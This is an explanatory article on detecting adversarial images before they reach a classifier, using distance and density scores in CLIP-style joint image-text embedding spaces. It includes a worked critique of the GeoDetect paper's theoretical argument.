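# Out-of-distribution detection in joint image-text embedding spaces for screening adversarial images

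## What the screen does and what it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "stop sign". If the classifier is built from a neural network, someone can make it give a wrong answer by shifting the picture's colours in a carefully computed pattern, so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image. A plainer term is "crafted image", meaning an image that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer.

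A screen is a detector that checks for adversarial images before they reach the downstream classifier, the model it protects. On a website that sorts users' photographs, for example, a neural network called an encoder turns each uploaded photograph into a vector of several hundred numbers. From that vector, the screen computes a score for how suspicious the image is. If the score is below a threshold, the image goes on to the classifier. If it is above, the screen flags the image and withholds it from the classifier, and the operator can reject it or ask a person to look.

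The usual alternative is to make the classifier itself more robust by training it on adversarial images. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this training is expensive and often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. A screen leaves the classifier unchanged. Its task is also easier in one respect, because it can reject a doubtful image without working out what the image shows.

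### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Many recent screens use an encoder from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding. Embeddings from both encoders have the same length, so images and text can be represented as points in a joint embedding space.

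CLIP compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In this method, called contrastive training, each step computes the similarity of every image with every text in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion false pairs per step.

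A model trained this way can classify images without any training on the classes in question, and for that reason the procedure has the name zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text, or prompt, for each class, typically "a photo of a {class}", and the text encoder embeds it. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity sₖ between the image and the prompt for each class k, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

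p(k) = exp(sₖ / t) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / t)

Here t is the temperature, a number learned in training that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3% when they wrote "A photo of a {label}." instead of just the class name, and by a further 3.5% when they averaged the embeddings of 80 different prompts.

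The temperature also explains why a small movement of an embedding can change CLIP's answer. In an invented case with two classes and t = 0.01, the lowest value that training allowed, a picture of a cat has similarity 0.26 to the cat prompt and 0.23 to the dog prompt, and CLIP gives "cat" a probability of about 95%. If an attacker lowers the cat similarity by 0.02 and raises the dog similarity by 0.02, the answer changes to "dog" with a probability of about 73%, although neither similarity looks odd by itself.

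CLIP is an aligned model, which means it keeps the image and text embeddings separate and only compares them. Fused models such as ALBEF and TCL also have separate encoders, but they add a multimodal encoder that merges the two embeddings. *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) describes how ALBEF first aligns the image and text representations and then merges them by cross-modal attention, which makes the processing of one input depend on the other. An image has one embedding in CLIP, whatever text accompanies it, but ALBEF also produces a merged embedding that changes with the text. A defender screening images for ALBEF therefore has to decide whether to watch the image embedding or the merged one, and an attacker can target either.

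### Crafted images and how attackers make them

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of an adversarial attack. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image X so that the classifier c changes its answer, c(X + δ) ≠ c(X), while the size of δ stays within a perturbation budget ε. The attacks tested in the paper are untargeted, so any wrong class counts as a success.

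The changes a budget permits depend on the norm used to measure them. A digital photograph stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm allows the attacker to change each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the scale. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, the input size of most CLIP models, has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay nearly untouched.

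Most published tests of these screens use a perturbation budget of 8/255. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, also study 1/255 and 4/255. Budgets this small exclude plainly visible manipulations, such as a misleading word written on an object.

Most attacks use the gradient of the target model's loss to find a harmful δ. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient shows how to change each colour value to increase the loss fastest. An attacker can compute the gradient only with access to the model's internals, called white-box access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Nine attacks recur in the tests.

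| Attack | How it changes the image | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | Moves every colour value by the full budget in one step, up or down according to the gradient | Change per colour value |
| BIM (basic iterative method) | Repeats smaller FGSM steps and cuts the result back to the budget after each | Change per colour value |
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | Works like BIM, usually from a random starting point within the budget | Change per colour value |
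| MI-FGSM (momentum iterative FGSM) | Carries over part of the earlier gradients at each step, so that the image more often fools other models as well | Change per colour value |
| AutoAttack | Runs a set of different attacks that need no tuning by hand | Change per colour value |
| Carlini-Wagner (CW) | Searches for a change that is both small and sufficient to produce a wrong class | Total change |
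| DeepFool | Steps towards the nearest estimated boundary between classes until the answer flips | Total change |
| Square | Tries random square patches and keeps those that help; needs no gradient | Change per colour value |
| Flow | Shifts pixels slightly from their places, which warps the image | Displacement of pixels |

Unlike the rest, the warps add no pattern of colour on top of the picture. A budget of 8/255 does not describe them well, because a shift of less than a pixel can greatly change colour values along a sharp edge.

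Attacks written for models like CLIP can alter text as well as images. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) introduced Co-Attack, which alters an image and its accompanying text together. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues test their screen on it, with the usual 8/255 for the image and one changed token (a word or piece of a word) for the text. They also use Sep-Attack, a variant that perturbs image and text independently.

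Tests differ in how they treat attacks that fail. According to *GIT* (2023), a paper on detecting several kinds of unreliable input, the common practice is to keep only the crafted images that the classifier gets wrong. *GIT* keeps the failed attacks too and counts them as correctly classified images. Either choice is defensible, but they imply different requirements for the screen. A screen meant to detect tampering should flag a failed attack, while one that only has to prevent wrong answers can let it through.

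### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

The screens are based on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which looks for inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. An OOD score measures how much an input differs from a set of normal data. "Out-of-distribution" can refer to two different conditions, and much confusion about these screens comes from treating them as one.

An image may have an unfamiliar subject. For example, a dog-breed classifier has no correct label for a photograph of a staircase, however clear the photograph is. Standard OOD tests are designed for this case. *GIT* describes the usual procedure, which uses images from a different dataset as the unknown inputs. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the tester uses SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers.

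An image may also have a familiar subject but unfamiliar pixel statistics. Pixel statistics here are the regularities of real photographs, such as how neighbouring colour values tend to vary together. A beagle photograph with a PGD perturbation still shows a breed on the list, but the perturbation adds a faint pattern across the whole picture that no camera would have produced.

A crafted image can have unfamiliar pixel statistics but a familiar subject, because attackers allow only tiny changes that preserve the content and search among them for one that the model handles badly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, point out that a successful perturbation can come with high confidence and plausible similarities between image and text. If the attack turns "beagle" into "corgi", a score for how closely the picture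 resembles any known breed will still be high.

An adversarial change that is hard to see may still be detectable in the image's embedding. Malik and colleagues describe clean images as lying on a broad region of CLIP's space, the clean manifold, and adversarial images as lying off it, in fragile regions that the attack finds. For a screen, this is what makes an adversarial image out of distribution (OOD). In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed using one score to detect both OOD and adversarial inputs, but a score's success at telling house numbers from animals is no evidence that it can detect a PGD perturbation.

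A screen that reacts to any departure from clean photographs will also flag some non-adversarial images. Heavy compression, blur or a poor sensor gives even a familiar subject unfamiliar pixel statistics.

### What the defender has to supply

A screen needs a clean reference set, a collection of unaltered images that the defender trusts, to define what is normal. The set can be small. Krakover and colleagues use 200 clean images from the dataset they want to protect. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compare each incoming image with a random batch of clean ones, 128 for CLIP and 64 for the fused models in their main tests. The reference images have to resemble those that will arrive later, which Krakover and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

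The defender may need crafted images as well as clean ones, even where a paper's description suggests otherwise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, argue for modelling clean images as the normal class so that unknown attacks stand out, but they train their detector on 1,999 clean images and 8,000 crafted ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues leave the encoder untouched but set their thresholds on a mixture of clean and crafted images. The screen of Krakover and colleagues comes closest to needing only clean images, but the researchers still used crafted images to help choose how to combine the similarities into one score.

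A defender does not know which attack is coming, so a screen needs to detect attacks that were absent from its training. Detecting PGD images is easier for a screen that was trained on them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who train a small network on top of a fixed CLIP-style model, therefore report results both for attacks included in training and for attacks left out.

### Which model the attack targets

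The published tests fall into two threat settings, and the difference lies in the model whose errors the attacker computes.

In a classifier-targeted attack, the attacker targets a classifier separate from the embedding model that screens the images. Krakover and colleagues test this setting by attacking four classifiers (Wide-ResNet, ResNet34, DeiT-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and using CLIP only to inspect the results. The setting suits tasks on which CLIP itself would be a poor classifier. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP weak on German traffic signs, satellite images and lymph node tumours, so anyone who needs to recognise these will probably run a specialised network and could use CLIP to screen its inputs.

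In an encoder-targeted attack, the attacker targets the same embedding model that the screen uses. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attack the zero-shot classifier of a CLIP-style model with full access to its encoder and gradients, and their detector uses features from the same fixed model. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attack the embedding directly, without using class names. Malik and colleagues test some attacks on the zero-shot scores and others on the visual features.

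Results for attacks on the embedding do not carry over to attacks on a separate classifier, or vice versa. An attack on an embedding tries to move it away from its original position, so a screen that measures distance in the same space measures what the attacker has increased, which can make detection easy. When the target is a separate classifier, any movement in CLIP's space is a by-product and may be small. The pattern of the perturbation also varies with the target. Krakover and colleagues show that FGSM leaves visibly different traces on the same picture depending on whether it attacks DeiT-Small or Wide-ResNet.

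Adversarial images are easy to detect in the encoder-targeted setting only while the attacker ignores the screen. An attacker who already has the encoder's gradients can mount an adaptive attack, adding the screen's score to the search to find an image that fools the classifier and passes the screen. The classifier-targeted setting does not give the attacker these gradients, but it assumes that the attacker does not know or does not care that the screen uses CLIP. A defender should not count on that, because OpenAI has published CLIP's weights. A detection rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the setting, the attack and the model under attack.

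### AUROC and FPR95

Most of the tests report AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen crafted image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect screen has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. A value well below 50% means that the screen tends to rate clean images as more suspicious than crafted ones.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, so lower is better. The tester sets the threshold so that the screen catches 95% of the crafted images, then measures the share of clean images the screen flags.

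Suppose a test has ten clean images, which score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and twenty crafted images. Eighteen of the crafted images score 12, one scores 7.5 and one scores 2.5. Pairing each crafted image with each clean one gives 200 pairs. The images at 12 score higher than the clean image in all 180 of their pairs, the image at 7.5 in seven, and the image at 2.5 in two. The crafted image therefore scores higher in 189 of the 200 pairs, an AUROC of 94.5%.

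To catch 95% of the crafted images, the screen must flag 19 of the 20, which means lowering the threshold to just below 7.5. Three of the ten clean images, those scoring 8, 9 and 10, are above that threshold and get flagged too. FPR95 is therefore 30%, even though most readers would call the AUROC excellent.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report an AUROC of 91.85% but an FPR95 of 29.41% for one of their scores in a test of attacks on ALBEF's image embedding, using ImageNet pictures. An operator who set the threshold to catch 95% of the adversarial images would also reject more than a quarter of the clean ones.

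## How an attack moves an image in the embedding space

A screen can recognise an embedding as abnormal only if clean images occupy a limited part of the space and an attack moves them out of it. Researchers have measured where clean images lie and how attacks move them in CLIP and similar models. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also argue mathematically that attacked images should lie further from clean ones, but their argument has serious gaps.

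### The shape of the clean data

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, studied a CLIP model with 512-dimensional embeddings. They used the validation set of MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and examined the embeddings before CLIP scales them to length 1.

Images and texts occupy separate regions of the space, and researchers call this separation the modality gap. In the MS-COCO data, two of each embedding's 512 numbers were enough to tell every image from every caption. An image is therefore close to its caption only relative to other captions. Contrastive training only requires the model to rank the true caption above the false ones, which it can do despite the gap.

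Neither region is centred on the origin. The length of the average image vector is 0.94 times the typical distance between an image and that average, and for texts the ratio is 1.03. All the images therefore lie in a limited range of directions from the origin, which researchers call the narrow cone. A ratio of 0.94 implies that two randomly chosen images have a cosine similarity of about 0.47 on average, compared with close to 0 for two random directions in 512 dimensions.

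Levi and Gilboa attribute the offset to a flaw in the training data. A large batch often contains several captions that would suit the same image, but training treats all except one as false. If the cloud of embeddings is off-centre, the model can reduce the penalty for these mislabelled pairs by putting common scenes near the average direction, where they are moderately similar to everything. When they shifted the image cloud towards or away from the origin, the training loss was lowest near the position CLIP had learned.

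The cloud is also hollow, with no image near its center, the average image. The mean distance from an image to that center is 7.59, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. This thin shell is typical of data with many dimensions, because the squared distance is a sum over hundreds of numbers and the unusually high and low ones largely cancel out. Some of the numbers vary much more than others, which stretches the shell into an ellipsoid, and correlations between them tilt it. Images form one such shell and texts another, which explains the "double ellipsoid" in the title.

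Clean image embeddings form a hollow shell, so an abnormal embedding can be closer to clean images than they typically are to each other. For example, an embedding at the shell's centre would be unlike any clean image, but it would be about 7.6 from each of them, while two random clean images are about 10.7 apart.

A clean image can also be far from the rest because of its subject. Levi and Gilboa define an image's conformity as its average cosine similarity to all the others. Unusual scenes have lower conformity than common ones, so a screen based on distance may flag a clean but unusual photograph.

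### Anisotropy and effective rank

A cloud of points is anisotropic if it spreads more in some directions than in others. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured anisotropy in several vision-language models because the theory behind their screen, GeoDetect, is based on it.

One of their measures is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the data really use. Put the embeddings in the rows of a matrix Z and compute its singular values, which describe how far the data extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Divide each singular value by their total to get its share pᵢ. Then:

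H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

effective rank = exp(H)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.2, although the data still extend in four directions. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues divide the result by log D, where D is the number of dimensions.

Their other two measures use the sum P(v) = Σᵢ exp(v · zᵢ), where zᵢ are the embeddings and v is one of the main directions of the data (an eigenvector of ZᵀZ). They compute P(v) for every such direction and compare the values:

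I₁ = smallest P(v) / largest P(v)

I₂ = standard deviation of P(v) / mean of P(v)

In a perfectly isotropic space P(v) is the same in every direction, so I₁ is 1 and I₂ is 0.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared vision-language models with ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's class labels without any text. ALBEF and the other vision-language models all had a lower I₁, a higher I₂ and a lower normalised effective rank than ResNet-50. They conclude that vision-language models are more anisotropic than supervised ones.

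The conclusion fits the ellipsoids in CLIP, but the comparison is not quite fair. Dividing by log D does not put models of different widths on one scale, so a model can score higher just because it is wider. A perfectly isotropic space would score D / log D, which is about 82 for 512 dimensions and about 269 for 2,048, the usual width of ResNet-50's final features. The formulas also do not subtract the average embedding, so a round cloud counts as anisotropic if it is off-centre.

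Neither problem weakens the theory much, because the theory requires only that the data spread more in some directions than in others. Almost all real data does this, including the features of a supervised classifier.

### What attacks do to an embedding

Krakover and colleagues altered Tiny-ImageNet images with FGSM and compared the CLIP embeddings of each original and its altered copy. The cosine similarity dropped clearly, even for small perturbation budgets. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity, so a drop in similarity means that the embedding has moved. The attacks targeted a classifier, so this movement is a side effect.

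Krakover and colleagues found that the distance between the average embedding of the clean images and that of the attacked images grew steadily with the attack budget. This suggests that attacked images tend to move in the same direction, which a drop in similarity alone does not show. If they moved in unrelated directions, the movements would cancel out and the average embedding would stay the same.

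Krakover and colleagues then tried the simplest screen based on this shift, scoring each image by its distance from where the shift is expected to end. The AUROC was 93.87% for FGSM and 89.21% for PGD, but only 66.31% for Carlini-Wagner and 66.78% for DeepFool. The attacks therefore do not all shift images in the same direction. They suggest this is because the pixel changes made by Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool tend to follow edges already in the picture, while those made by the other attacks look more like noise.

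Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared clean and adversarial image embeddings on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet's classes, using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The adversarial embeddings had a larger share of their energy (squared length) in directions where clean embeddings have little.

They confirmed this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. They rebuilt every embedding using only the ten main directions of the clean embeddings. The reconstruction error was larger for adversarial embeddings than for clean ones.

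When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared clean and adversarial embeddings one direction at a time, the distributions differed most along the main directions, roughly the first twenty. An attack evidently rearranges images within the part of the space where clean ones lie, as well as adding a component in an unused direction.

*Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* reports that measures of the data's overall shape change steadily as the share of attacked samples rises.

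### GeoDetect's argument

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues want to explain why attacked embeddings lie further from clean ones. Their argument has two assumptions, two lemmas and a theorem.

Assumption 1 is that the clean embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that they vary more in some directions than in others. Their covariance matrix Σ is therefore not a multiple of the identity matrix I.

Assumption 2 is that every clean embedding lies within a distance α of a manifold M (a smooth surface that may be curved), and that both clean and adversarial embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the normal distribution in many dimensions.

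Lemma 1 describes the best attack. The attacker is supposed to make the adversarial distribution as different as possible from the clean one, as measured by the KL divergence. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, centred on the clean embedding z and the adversarial embedding z′, the divergence is

½ (z′ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z′ − z)

This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as long if it goes in a direction where the data vary little. The lemma gives the optimal adversarial embedding as

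z′* = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ λz, with λ > 0

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint in the optimisation. Increasing λ reduces how far the embedding moves, almost to zero when λ is large.

According to Lemma 2, this z′* lies at least γ away from the manifold, where γ is greater than α. In the paper's account, the attack suppresses the embedding's components along the manifold and amplifies those that point away from it.

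By Theorem 1, if γ is more than 3α, the expected distance to a random clean embedding is greater from the adversarial embedding than from the original. This would justify GeoDetect's use of a random batch of clean images for comparison.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues say the formula in Lemma 1 was inspired by a theorem in *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024). That theorem also begins by maximising the Mahalanobis distance between z′ and z. The distance has no maximum unless z′ is constrained, so Zhang and colleagues fix the length of z′ at 1. They then switch to a problem they call equivalent, which is to find the shortest z′ whose squared Mahalanobis distance from z is at most 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives z′ + λΣ⁻¹(z′ − z) = 0, and the formula follows.

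The original problem is to find a point far from z, whereas the replacement is to find the point nearest the origin without going far from z.

### An independent check of the theorem

The calculations in this subsection test the lemmas and the theorem as stated, and they do not come from the papers unless the text names one. A counterexample disproves a statement regardless of the proof given for it. The measurements above and GeoDetect's detection results do not depend on the theorem.

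Take a space of two dimensions with a mean of zero and Σ = diag(9, 0.01). Clean embeddings then have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, and the first axis can stand for the manifold. For a clean embedding z = (3, 0.1) and λ = 1, Lemma 1 gives

z′* = (3 / 10, 0.1 / 1.01) ≈ (0.3, 0.099)

The clean embeddings have mean zero and total variance 9.01, so the expected squared distance from any point to a random clean embedding is the point's squared length plus 9.01. This is 9.01 + 9.01 = 18.02 for z and 0.10 + 9.01 = 9.11 for z′*. The attack roughly halves the expected squared distance, whereas the theorem requires the expected distance to increase.

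Lemma 2 fails in the same example because the embedding's distance from the first axis fell from 0.1 to 0.099. Only the second axis's share of the squared length grew, from about 0.1% to about 10%.

The outcome does not depend on the numbers in the example. In a direction where the clean data have variance σ², the formula multiplies the embedding's component by λ / (σ² + λ), which is always between 0 and 1. Every component shrinks, so with a mean of zero the embedding moves closer to the clean data, whether one uses the distance or its square. The PCA error would shrink too, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured a larger error.

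#### A mean away from zero

The theorem might still hold for CLIP because CLIP's embeddings do not have a mean of zero. The formula pulls an embedding towards the origin, which can move it away from clean data centred elsewhere. Suppose the clean data in the example are centred on (10, 0) and z is (13, 0.1). The attack then moves z to (1.3, 0.099), and the expected squared distance rises from 18.02 to about 84.7.

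Whether this happens depends on how far the cloud is from the origin. Consider a direction with mean μ and variance σ², and write a for λ / (σ² + λ). Averaged over all clean embeddings, the attack changes the squared deviation from the mean from σ² to (1 − a)²μ² + a²σ². The new value is larger only if

μ² > σ² + 2λ

When the movement is small, λ is large and the condition is harder to meet. Under the formula, a slight enough attack moves embeddings closer to the clean data on average, wherever the mean is.

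At the other extreme, λ is close to zero and the formula sends every embedding to the origin. With the ratio of 0.94 that Levi and Gilboa found for images, the expected squared distance from the origin to a random image is 1.88 times the total variance. The figure for two random images is 2, so attacked images still end up slightly closer to a random image than another random image would be. With the ratio of 1.03 for texts, the distance from the origin is 2.06 times the total variance, so they end up slightly further away. For values of λ in between, the result depends on how the mean lines up with the directions of greatest variance. A non-zero mean therefore makes the theorem hold in some cases, but not in general.

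#### A local batch

Lemma 2 refers to the manifold formed by clean embeddings "within a local batch". If that means close neighbours of the image, such as other pictures of beagles, the theorem looks more plausible. These neighbours are much closer to each other than to the origin, so even a small pull towards the origin moves the image away from them.

GeoDetect, however, draws its reference batch at random, and 128 random pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 classes are not a neighbourhood. Theorem 1 also compares the image with a random clean embedding. Even if we modelled a neighbourhood as a small Gaussian cloud, we would normally measure positions from its centre, which makes the mean zero again.

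The local reading is also meant to justify the Gaussian assumption, but it does not. The argument relies on curved surfaces looking flat close up, and flatness describes a surface's shape, not how densely the points cover it. Close up, a smooth distribution looks roughly uniform rather than bell-shaped.

The Gaussian assumption is wrong for CLIP as a whole. In a supplement, Levi and Gilboa rescaled the embeddings so that every direction had a variance of 1, then measured how much the lengths of the vectors varied. The standard deviation was about 4.1 for images and 4.6 for texts, roughly 6 times the 0.71 expected from a Gaussian. They report a ratio of 8 to 9 because they use one half, which is the Gaussian variance, as the standard deviation, but either ratio rules out a Gaussian.

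#### Distance from the manifold

Theorem 1 also has a problem that does not depend on Lemma 1. It relies on the inference that an embedding far from the manifold is far from the points on it, and the thin shell is a counterexample. Let M be the shell of clean images, simplified to a sphere of radius 7.6, and let α be 2, which covers nearly all of those images. An embedding at the centre is 7.6 from M, which is more than 3α, but it is closer to a random clean image than another clean image would be, as calculated earlier.

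A different model of the attacker gives the result that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues wanted. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) gives a formula for the perturbation that most reduces the likelihood of a point under a Gaussian, when the length of the perturbation is limited but the length of the final vector is not. This perturbation moves the point away from the mean in every direction, and most strongly where the data vary least. In the example with a mean of zero, a perturbation of length 1 moves (3, 0.1) to about (3.00, 1.10), and the expected squared distance rises from 18.02 to 19.24.

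This matches the measured pattern of more energy in rarely used directions and a larger PCA error, but it doesn't prove anything about real attacks. A real attacker tries to change a class or move an embedding away from its original position, under a limit on how much the pixels can change. Researchers have to measure how the encoder converts a small pixel change into a movement of the embedding for each model and attack.

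Even a correct theorem about average distance would not explain one of GeoDetect's main scores, which uses only the ten nearest images in the batch. Suppose clean embeddings form two tight, equal-sized clusters on a line, at −10 and +10, and an attack moves an image from one cluster to 0. The image's average distance to the clean images stays at about 10, but its distance to the nearest ones rises from almost 0 to about 10, so only a nearest-neighbour score would detect the change.

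## Distance and density scores on the image embedding

The most direct screens compare an incoming image's embedding with the embeddings of clean images, and flag the image if its embedding is too far from them or has too few of them nearby. GeoDetect uses four such scores. All four are older than CLIP, and researchers first applied them to the features of ordinary classifiers.

### Scores from a classifier's own features

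A classifier's features are the intermediate numbers its layers compute from an image. The last layer turns the final features into class probabilities. These probabilities are weak evidence of an attack, because a classifier can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. Lee and colleagues (2018) therefore scored the features instead in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

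They assumed that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with a separate mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. An image with features f then gets the score

M = max over c of −(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, so a low M is suspicious.

Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to class probabilities of the same form as a classifier's last layer. The converse does not hold, so a trained classifier's features need not be Gaussian. Their experiment is better support, because they matched the classifier's accuracy by assigning each test image to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance.

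They also scored the earlier layers and combined the scores from all the layers in a weighted sum. They set the weights by logistic regression, which learns from examples how much each score should count towards a yes-or-no answer. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the foreign data, they set the threshold to pass 95% of the normal images. They caught 54.5% of the house numbers with the final features alone and 91.5% with all the layers.

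The full method caught 95.8% of adversarial images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, at the same kind of threshold. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), previously the best detector, caught 82.9%.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) had proposed LID as a detector in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. LID estimates how many directions the data spread in around a given point. If the data lie along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of other points inside it. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in m dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵐ. Let F(r) be the share of the data within distance r of the point. Then

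LID(r) = r F′(r) / F(r)

and the LID of the point is the limit as r goes to zero.

Ma and colleagues expect crafted images to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can change every coordinate of an image, while clean data vary in far fewer directions. The crafted image leaves the surface its clean neighbours lie on, and the points around it then come from several such surfaces.

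A simple calculation suggests that LID can rise just because an image lies away from the clean data, if that gap is large compared with the spread of the neighbours. Suppose clean points are spread evenly along a straight line and an image lies at distance δ from the line. The number of clean points within distance r of the image is proportional to √(r² − δ²), which gives LID(r) = r² / (r² − δ²). This is 1 for an image on the line and about 5.8 when δ = 1 and r = 1.1, although the clean points spread in only one direction in both cases.

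Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) can distinguish adversarial images from normal ones when other scores cannot. In an example illustrated by Ma and colleagues, a normal point and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours within a fixed distance. The two points also have the same mean distance to those neighbours (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92), but the estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

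LID generally detected adversarial images better than earlier methods across five attacks and three datasets, and the gap in LID between clean and adversarial images was wider in deeper layers. Using 20 neighbours from a random sample of 100 clean images was enough to tell the two apart. The detector was trained on clean images, adversarial images, and images with random noise of the same size as the attack, which were labelled as harmless.

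In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested LID on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and found it ineffective when the attacker had crafted the images on a different network. A CLIP screen faces the same situation when the attack targets the classifier. The study did not cover CLIP, but its result is a reason to doubt that LID works equally well in both threat settings.

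### GeoDetect step by step

GAD-VLP (2025), an earlier paper by the same five researchers as GeoDetect, applied these scores to vision-language models. According to Vashagh and Razavi-Far, it applies LID, nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density to embeddings from either a single encoder or the multimodal one. GeoDetect uses the same four scores and adds the argument about anisotropy.

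The procedure has five steps:

1. The defender draws a random reference batch from a set of clean images.
2. The encoder embeds the incoming image and the batch.
3. The defender computes a score from the position of the incoming embedding relative to the clean ones.
4. To calibrate the screen, the defender attacks a set of clean images, scores the originals and the crafted copies, and chooses a threshold that separates them.
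5. The screen flags any later image on the wrong side of the threshold.

The fourth step is different for LID because Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compute it at several layers of the image encoder. Each image gets a list of LID values, and a logistic regression fitted to the clean and crafted examples combines them. For fused models, the list also includes a value for the merged embedding. Each of the other three scores is a single number computed only from the image encoder's output.

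### The four scores

Let z be the embedding of the incoming image and z₁ to zₙ the clean reference embeddings. Let r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k be the distances from z to its k nearest reference embeddings.

**k-nearest-neighbour distance (k-NN)** is the average of these distances:

k-NN = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

The nearest-neighbour distance score rises when an image's embedding moves away from its closest clean neighbours in any direction, but it is also high for a clean image with an unusual subject.

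**LID** has to be estimated, because the batch gives only a few distances and not the whole function F. The estimate is

LID = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

This formula uses only ratios of distances, so the result does not change if every distance doubles. LID is high when the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance.

Four invented sets of three distances show how the two scores differ.

| Distances to the three nearest neighbours | k-NN | LID |
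|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55 | about 11 |
| 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.82 | about 41 |
| 1.00, 1.10, 1.20 | 1.10 | about 11 |
| 0.54, 0.55, 0.56 | 0.55 | about 55 |

If the top row is a clean image and the next row is its adversarial copy, both scores rise and either could detect the attack. If the attack instead produced neighbor distances of 1.00, 1.10 and 1.20, the k-NN distance would double but LID would not change. Distances of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.56 would raise LID fivefold without changing the k-NN distance.

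**Kernel density estimation (KDE)** places a small bump on each clean embedding and adds up their heights at z:

KDE = (1/n) Σⱼ K(z − zⱼ)

A low KDE value is suspicious. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use a Gaussian bump with a bandwidth, or width, of 0.1. If the bandwidth is in the same units as the distances, the bump's height falls off as exp(−r² / 0.02). For distances of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the nearest neighbour then supplies about 93% of the total. A narrow bump makes KDE depend on one or two images in the batch, but widening it would make near and far images harder to tell apart.

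**Mahalanobis distance** is measured here from the mean μ of the clean embeddings:

Mahalanobis = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

It responds strongly to a small movement in a direction where clean images hardly vary, which would barely change the k-NN score. But because it uses a single mean, it can miss attacked embeddings that fall between clusters. In the earlier example of clean clusters at −10 and +10, an attacked embedding at 0 is exactly at the mean and gets the most normal score possible.

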